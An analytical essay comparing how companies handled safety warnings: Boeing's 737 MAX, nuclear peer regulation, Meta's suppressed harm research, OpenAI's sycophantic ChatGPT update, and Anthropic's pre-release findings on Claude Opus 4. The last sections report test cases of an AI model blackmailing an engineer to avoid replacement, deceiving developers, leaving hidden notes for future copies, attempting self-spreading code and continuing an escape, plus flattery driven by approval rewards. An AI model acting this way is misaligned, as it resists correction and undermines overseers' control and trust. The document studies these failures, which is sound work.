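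The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it repeatedly. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Drawing attention to MCAS could therefore have been costly, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated activation and judged the result catastrophic.

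On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December, its analysts estimated that, if nothing else changed, the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. With a service life of 30 to 45 years, that would be one every two or three years. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software.

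The decision was not quite as reckless as it looks from the estimate, which assumed that nobody would correct the software. The FAA believed that its instructions made the risk tolerable until Boeing did so. But the instructions depended on pilots recognising an unfamiliar fault within seconds, and the first crash had already raised doubts about whether they could. The corrected software was still not ready on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

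Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, with the FAA among the last. The FAA lifted its order after 20 months, in November 2020. By January 2020, Boeing had estimated the total cost at more than $18 billion. Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing in 2019. The grounding put Boeing much further behind Airbus than a few months' delay in 2018 would have.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy by Boeing's management and an FAA too close to the company it oversaw. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the report's five main factors. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but it draws on an estimated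 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that the regulations needed fixing if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

Competition explains part of the case. It gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to avoid retraining pilots, but relying on a single sensor was also bad engineering, which a more independent regulator might have caught.

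### Why nuclear operators policed one another

The American nuclear industry also ignored a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send new instructions to other plants, but it did not. In March 1979 the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core.

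Later that year, the companies operating nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies, and it circulates reports of incidents so that plants can learn from each other's near misses. INPO also grades the plants and keeps the grades from the public, but it lets the companies' chief executives compare them, so those whose plants do poorly are embarrassed in front of the peers whose opinions matter most to them.

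The companies cooperated because a second serious accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's assessments into account, so a bad grade can cost a company money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up these incentives with its power to shut a plant.

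Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s, which is some evidence of improvement. The decline can't be attributed to INPO alone, because the regulator had also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO criticised the plant's management privately for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left. The system did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, after the plant's owner had persuaded the commission to let it postpone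 an inspection.

### What separates the cases

American nuclear operators barely competed in 1979. Most were regional monopolies whose regulators let them recover approved costs from their customers. A company that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers could not switch to a rival. The companies also gained nothing from each other's accidents, whereas Airbus could sell more aircraft while the 737 MAX was grounded. INPO is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that fierce rivals can police one another.

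The industries also differed in who could stop an operation from going ahead. At NASA, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and then waived it himself. The FAA had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's own employees. A nuclear operator faced inspectors from other companies, an insurer with money at stake and a regulator that could close the plant. Its licence also listed conditions under which the reactor had to shut down, so a shutdown did not depend on an engineer persuading managers.

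*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes mandatory insurance for frontier developers, which would recreate part of this arrangement. AI developers would still be rivals, because they sell similar products to the same customers, who can switch much more easily than a household can change its power station. An American scheme might also leave out foreign competitors, while nuclear operators could not move their reactors abroad. And insurers could judge reactors using decades of engineering standards, whereas experts still disagree about how to test whether a frontier model is safe.

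## What social media companies did with their own research on harm

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was itself called Facebook until October 2021, resembles AI developers more closely than NASA or a nuclear operator does. It constantly changes its software, measures how billions of people respond, and competes with YouTube and TikTok for their time. It also hired social scientists to find out whether its products harmed people, so it was well placed to learn from deployment.

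Leaks and lawsuits let outsiders trace some findings from the researchers to the executives. Critics and opposing lawyers chose many of the documents, which probably makes Meta's record look worse than it is. AI developers' accounts of themselves, by contrast, are biased in their own favor.

### A ranking formula that rewarded arguments

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in users' feeds. People had been commenting and sharing less, and the company wanted more of what it called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer. According to documents that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021, the formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction such as an angry face and 30 for a substantial comment.

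People comment a lot when they are arguing. Facebook's data scientists warned that the formula was rewarding outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe also complained. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the change had led them to raise the negative share of their posts from 50% to 80%.

Staff proposed that the formula stop boosting posts it predicted would be widely reshared. Facebook made this change for political and health content in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg resisted extending it to other subjects. An employee wrote in notes that April that the company would not go ahead if there was a "material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people would find ways to exploit any such formula, and that Facebook had a team to deal with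 the problem.

Safety changes sometimes reduced user activity less than managers feared. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in ranking posts to zero. According to the Washington Post, its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. This was only a partial fix, since the company still ranked posts by the interactions it expected them to get, but it was a good one that Facebook could have made years earlier.

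Competition does not fully explain the delay. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a senator asked Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, whether the company was intensifying its algorithms to compete with TikTok. He answered that it was "so much sillier than that", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). When he had tried to make the ranking safer, engineers told him they didn't look at the individual weights. If engagement went up, they assumed the formula was good.

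### What the Instagram studies could show

The Journal's best-known finding came from a 2019 Instagram presentation: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents before leaving the company.

Facebook published two of the research presentations two weeks later, with notes on their limitations. One study combined a survey of about 2,500 British and American teenagers with closer study of 40 of them. Another surveyed more than 20,000 users in six countries. But the figure of one in three applied only to girls who had already said they had problems with body image, and NPR reported that there were about 150 of them. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 32% from a group that size would be consistent with a true figure between about 25% and 39%.

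The surveys also relied on teenagers' own views of how Instagram had affected them, with no comparison group of similar teenagers who didn't use it. The results could show that many struggling girls blamed Instagram, but not that it was the cause. Facebook accused the Journal of quoting selectively. On 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

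Those objections to the headlines were fair, but they don't explain what the company did with the findings. Senior executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. Staff had tested one remedy, hiding the number of likes on posts, and found no overall improvement in well-being. They still recommended it, partly because parents and journalists would see it as a sign that the company cared. In May 2021 Instagram let users hide the numbers. A stronger remedy could have driven young users away, and people aged 22 or younger made up more than 40% of Instagram's audience.

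Public exposure had more effect than the research. Within two weeks of the Journal's article, Instagram halted work on a version for children under 13. It made a bigger change in September 2024, about five years after the original finding, when it introduced teen accounts. These are private by default, restrict messages from strangers and require users under 16 to get a parent's permission to loosen the settings. A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and several academics tested 47 of Instagram's protections for teenagers and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called their report misleading.

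### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta also worked with the survey company Nielsen on an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that could provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The public learned of this in November 2025 from unredacted filings in a lawsuit by American school districts.

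According to the filings, Meta stopped further work and attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. But staff told Nick Clegg, then its head of global policy, that the findings were valid. Another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and report that they do. Legal Reader reported that Stone described Mercury as a pilot designed to overcome this expectation effect, and said Meta stopped it because it had failed to do so.

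Participants' expectations could have affected the results, because they knew they were taking a week off Facebook. But later evidence also suggests that leaving the site helps. In 2025 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues published a much larger experiment, with about 20,000 Facebook users, which they had run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Expectations could have influenced these participants too, and such a small average could conceal greater harm to a few people.

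Mercury was therefore weak evidence of serious harm, but a good reason to design a better study. Meta didn't block all research of this kind, since it cooperated with the election experiment. Still, conclusive evidence of harm could have been awkward for a company that sells advertising, because it would have suggested that people were better off using Facebook less.

### Research under legal supervision

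After Haugen's disclosures, Meta tightened control over its researchers. Cayce Savage, who studied children's safety in Meta's virtual reality products, testified that the company gave her a "legal counterpart" who decided what she could study and checked that her reports would not create risk if they became public. She wanted to measure how many children experienced harassment or sexual solicitation in virtual reality, but Meta would not allow it. In her written testimony, *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she added that by 2023 she could not have published her own reports from early 2022.

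Sattizahn, who also worked on virtual reality, gave a similar account. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he wrote that lawyers rejected some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results, and that they edited nearly every report he produced after 2021. In Germany, a teenage boy told researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother. According to PBS News' *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Sattizahn's supervisor ordered the recording deleted.

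Meta replied that its lawyers never edited results and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It also argued that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn answered that the boy's mother had consented and that the number of studies meant little if Meta had designed them to avoid evidence of harm.

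He may have had a grievance, since Meta fired him in 2024, about six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy. But four other current and former employees joined him and Savage in the disclosure, which included thousands of pages of documents. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court reached a compatible conclusion after examining other Meta documents. She found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

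Companies can normally keep their lawyers' advice secret, but not when they seek it to further a crime or fraud. Williams found probable cause, a lower standard than proof at trial, to apply that exception. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported that Meta disagreed and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings. In July 2026 an appeals court declined to step in because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta's side.

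### The trials of 2026

In March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation and damage to children's mental health. The jury set a penalty of $375 million for thousands of violations of consumer law, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). State investigators had posed as children online to record sexual solicitations and Meta's response to them. Meta's lawyers argued that the company disclosed risks and worked to remove harmful content, and that investing in safety was "good for business".

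In August a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and change its products. The changes include limiting teenagers to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined and sending them no notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., according to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. The judge refused the state's request for changes to the ranking algorithms, which Facebook's own staff had questioned. Meta said it would appeal.

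In the Los Angeles case, a young woman known as K.G.M. blamed Instagram and YouTube for her anxiety and depression. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so her lawyers sued over design features such as endless scrolling. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors found, by ten votes to two, that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. The jurors awarded her $6 million, including $4.2 million from Meta, according to The Daily Upside. Meta appealed in July. The verdict doesn't settle the scientific question, since experts still don't agree on a definition of social media addiction and the jurors were judging one person's case.

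A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both when Meta did the same around the start of jury selection in late October, which left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta was not the only company accused of putting engagement first, since rivals with similar features faced similar claims.

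New Mexico's $942 million equals about six days of Meta's profit in 2025, which was about $60 billion for the year. Meta's share price barely moved, according to KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, more than three months of profit, and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement added roughly $10 billion to Meta's legal expenses in the third quarter, when its operating income was 37% lower than a year earlier, according to the L.A. Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The penalty in that headline comes from a separate case, and Meta plans to appeal.

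These sums might have changed Meta's decisions in 2019 if its executives had expected them. By the time they arrived, the company had profited from its design choices for years. MLex (2026) reported that jurors at another trial, in Tennessee, saw evidence that Meta had known about sexual harassment in Instagram messages for years before it introduced a nudity filter in 2024.

### Would AI developers stop looking?

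Several writers expect AI companies to face the same kind of lawsuit. Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* that people suing chatbot makers also blame deliberate design choices and a rush to market. AI developers may have less legal protection than Meta. Olson (2026) reports in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that legal experts think Section 230 doesn't cover AI models, because the models produce their own content. Olson also points to the many internal warnings and test results that juries could read.

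Such lawsuits could discourage companies from looking for problems. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (2026), the CNBC journalist Jonathan Vanian argues that the researchers Facebook hired to show it took harm seriously became a liability. *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026), in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, quotes Kate Blocker of Children and Screens, an organisation that studies children and digital media. She also thinks companies may now see continuing research as a liability, and wants more support for independent researchers.

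Senator Amy Klobuchar argued the opposite at the 2025 hearing. She said that when an appliance or a tyre explodes, the manufacturer gets sued, and that this is a major reason to fix the product. Both effects are possible, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find it early but also a reason to avoid creating written proof that it knew.

Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020 and restricted its researchers after the 2021 leak, well before any jury had ruled against it. This timing complicates the claim that court judgments discourage research, since bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits were apparently enough to discourage it. Shielding companies from liability would therefore not necessarily lead them to do more research, and it would remove one of the few ways for outsiders to obtain that research.

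The two verdicts also rested more on what the companies failed to disclose than on their having done research. The New Mexico jury objected to concealment and misleading statements, and the Los Angeles jury to a failure to warn. A developer that publishes an unflattering test result is less exposed to those charges. Not knowing about a danger offers limited protection anyway, because a company can be negligent for failing to discover what a careful company would have found. Meta's attempts to limit its research also became evidence.

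AI developers already publish more of their bad news than Meta did. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that one of its models had attempted blackmail in a test. But developers do this inconsistently. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, and that Google had published the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

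Developers have a commercial reason to study faults that put customers off, but a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it may attract more use. Its developer is then in a position much closer to Meta's. Dependence is the harm AI companies are most likely to stop studying, and the one for which outside researchers most need access to company data. Publishing the results would protect users only if the company also acted on them; otherwise, it would mainly give future plaintiffs proof that the company knew about the harm.

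## The withdrawal of a flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT days after releasing it, because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The rollback is unusually well documented, so outsiders can compare the company's account with those of its staff. OpenAI published two post-mortems, and the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

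Researchers call the fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for models that pursue human approval above everything else, for instance by agreeing with people instead of giving them better answers. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, the update also encouraged people's anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

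### How the update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two post-mortems, the company makes such updates by first training the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In April OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

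An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. The flattering answer wins whenever approval counts for more than 37.5%.

OpenAI's own explanation is more tentative. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed only too much attention to short-term feedback.

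According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return the next day.

OpenAI also had a team check each version's tone by talking to it. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the journalists that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says instead that some testers found the model slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. If the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted.

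OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had only people's impressions to weigh against the numbers in the update's favour. It considered holding the update back but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers similarly had good reasons to worry but no measurements that settled the matter.

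### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

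OpenAI responded quickly, and several things made this easy. It ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version, and users lost only an update they had had for a few days. In OpenAI's tests, people had come back more often with the update, so the rollback may have reduced use of the product. But keeping the update would have prolonged the public embarrassment.

The rollback went back only to a version from late March, which staff called GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained on X about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form.

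OpenAI had received warnings before April. In March Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also published research on users' well-being. In a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, because lonely or distressed people may use it more.

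The researchers suggested a simple measure, encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. The journalists found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot was to blame, though some families have sued.

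### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Editing the system prompt was a patch and restoring GG was a rollback. Neither affected how OpenAI would approve its next update. For that, the company promised to change its method in several ways:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good.
- Every update would go through tests for sycophancy before release.
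- Testers' impressions would carry more weight, and some users might try new versions early.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

The first measured results came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. This time OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of test messages, while GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its slower "thinking" version 0.040 (lower is better). Early A/B tests with real users showed a similar improvement, with sycophantic answers 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones.

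Those reductions are large, but OpenAI measured them itself. Rewarding a model for a low sycophancy score can also teach it to flatter in ways the scorer misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, makes this objection but accepts that subtler flattery is a big improvement in the short term. The result from real conversations is somewhat more reassuring than the fixed test, but the objection still applies if the same kind of scorer judged both.

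Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at a related task, detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had updated the model again that month with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

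It is harder to tell whether the improvement in sycophancy lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT adopted that August, lists no sycophancy test among its contents. OpenAI may still run one privately. The card does give results for simulated users who draw the model into long, difficult conversations. Converted into failure rates, they show the share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's rules:

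| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.6% | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 8.9% |

OpenAI made these conversations deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Still, Sol failed three times as often as its predecessor in conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant increase, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company explained that it had seen no increase in bad responses during trials with real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had said much the same about a decline in performance on emotional reliance that was not statistically significant.

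As in April 2025, OpenAI gave favourable evidence from users more weight than a warning. But the 2026 decision was easier to defend, because OpenAI says it looked directly for the harm, whereas the 2025 A/B tests mainly showed that people liked the model.

Bad behaviour can still block a model at OpenAI, at least from internal use. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), its precautions for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, included an alignment evaluation that could stop employees from using a model internally. OpenAI introduced those precautions for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence of whether it would delay a chatbot for being too agreeable.

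### When users wanted the flattery back

On 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 launched, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT to spare people a confusing menu. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to announce even small changes in advance.

Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted one who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and described its warmth as almost human. Others announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman relented within a day, as MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported, and by 12 August all paying users could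 choose GPT-4o again.

By OpenAI's own measure, the model it brought back was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. Shortly before the replacement's launch, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

There was a reasonable case for restoring GPT-4o. GPT-5 remained the default, so most people still got the less flattering model. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, pointed out that a sudden removal could itself hurt people who relied on ChatGPT for advice about their lives. Altman also called the abrupt withdrawal a mistake, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Retiring the model gradually, with support for users who depended on it, would have met this concern better than removing it overnight or restoring it with no end date.

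In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, answered that the company wanted ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals. She said it looked at whether users returned because this showed that the product was useful. That is often true, but people also returned more often to HH. A count of returning users can't show whether a chatbot solves their problems or makes them dependent, much as Facebook's interaction metric couldn't show whether people were having a good conversation or a quarrel.

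In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Weeks later the company estimated that 0.07% of users still showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, or how many would have been unwell without it.

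OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that people could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. The 0.1% figure understates demand because free users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that some business and education customers kept it until April, and that outside software developers could still build on it.

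OpenAI acted within days both times users protested, once to remove flattery and once to restore a model known for it. The April rollback is therefore weaker evidence that the company acts on safety lessons than it first appears, and may mainly show that OpenAI listens to loud customers. People who enjoy a chatbot's flattery are unlikely to complain about it, even if it is harming them, so someone inside the company has to object on their behalf. The testers objected in April, and the researchers had objected before them, but in both cases the product went ahead unchanged until the problem became public.

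For this reason, the changes OpenAI promised to make to its method matter more than the speed of the rollback. OpenAI made a real change when it trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and it kept that model as the default even after some customers objected. But it left GPT-4o available for another six months to the people most attached to it, and withdrew it only after nearly everyone else had switched to other models.

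## Whether misalignment found before release has changed launches

Users protested against ChatGPT's flattery, but they cannot protest against misbehaviour that appears only in a developer's own tests. The developer must then weigh a fault that few outsiders know about against a launch that customers and investors are waiting for.

Anthropic has said that it found serious misbehaviour in early versions of Claude Opus 4, retrained the model and released it in May 2025. OpenAI has said that it found misbehaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled its release in September 2026 and released a successor seven weeks later.

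### What testers found in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 (a version saved partway through training). Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports Apollo's finding that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading programs, and it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed and that the model wasn't capable of causing a catastrophe, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

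Anthropic released a later version. The company had seen similar behaviour itself and attributed most of it to the early model obeying harmful instructions in its system prompt. Some early candidates had readily planned terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training, and restoring it was part of the fix. After several rounds of other corrections, the company judged the final model about as cautious as earlier models.

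But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audits that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. This inference is the weakest part of its case for release. Anthropic pointed out that Apollo's tests were artificial, since most included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost". That is a good reason to interpret the results cautiously, but repeating the tests would have shown directly how much the retraining had helped.

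The final model still did badly on Anthropic's own blackmail test. In this test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values, the model threatened in 84% of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models also used blackmail, but less often.

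Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate shows that training had failed to rule out blackmail, but it is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary work.

Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4 with another fault largely uncorrected. When testers told the model that it had already copied itself off the company's servers without permission, it generally continued the escape. Anthropic found that its usual training did little to discourage this, and added specific corrections only very late. It relied instead on its computer security and on evidence that the model rarely started such attempts.

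Anthropic acknowledged concerning behaviour in Claude Opus 4 "along many dimensions" but gave three reasons for releasing it anyway. Testing had found no consistent hidden goal, the model usually preferred safe behaviour, and it was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own. The model nearly always described openly what it was doing. Anthropic also considered whether it had missed subtler misbehaviour, and reasoned that a model that hid most of its attempts should also have made some half-hidden ones that testers could catch. Dozens of hours of human review found only blatant ones. This argument is reasonable if the model's skill at hiding varies, but it would fail if the model could hide almost everything.

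These reasons justified releasing a clumsy model but would not justify releasing a more capable one with the same behavior. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4's greater abilities might increase the risk somewhat. The company also had something to lose by waiting, since its new models had outperformed OpenAI's latest in a software engineering test, according to Fortune. Outsiders can't tell whether the repairs postponed the launch.

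### From a patch to a changed method

Anthropic continued to work on the problem after the launch. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail: Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, with no examples of Claude using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model probably relied on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about rebellious machines. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

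The researchers then tried different kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
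| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

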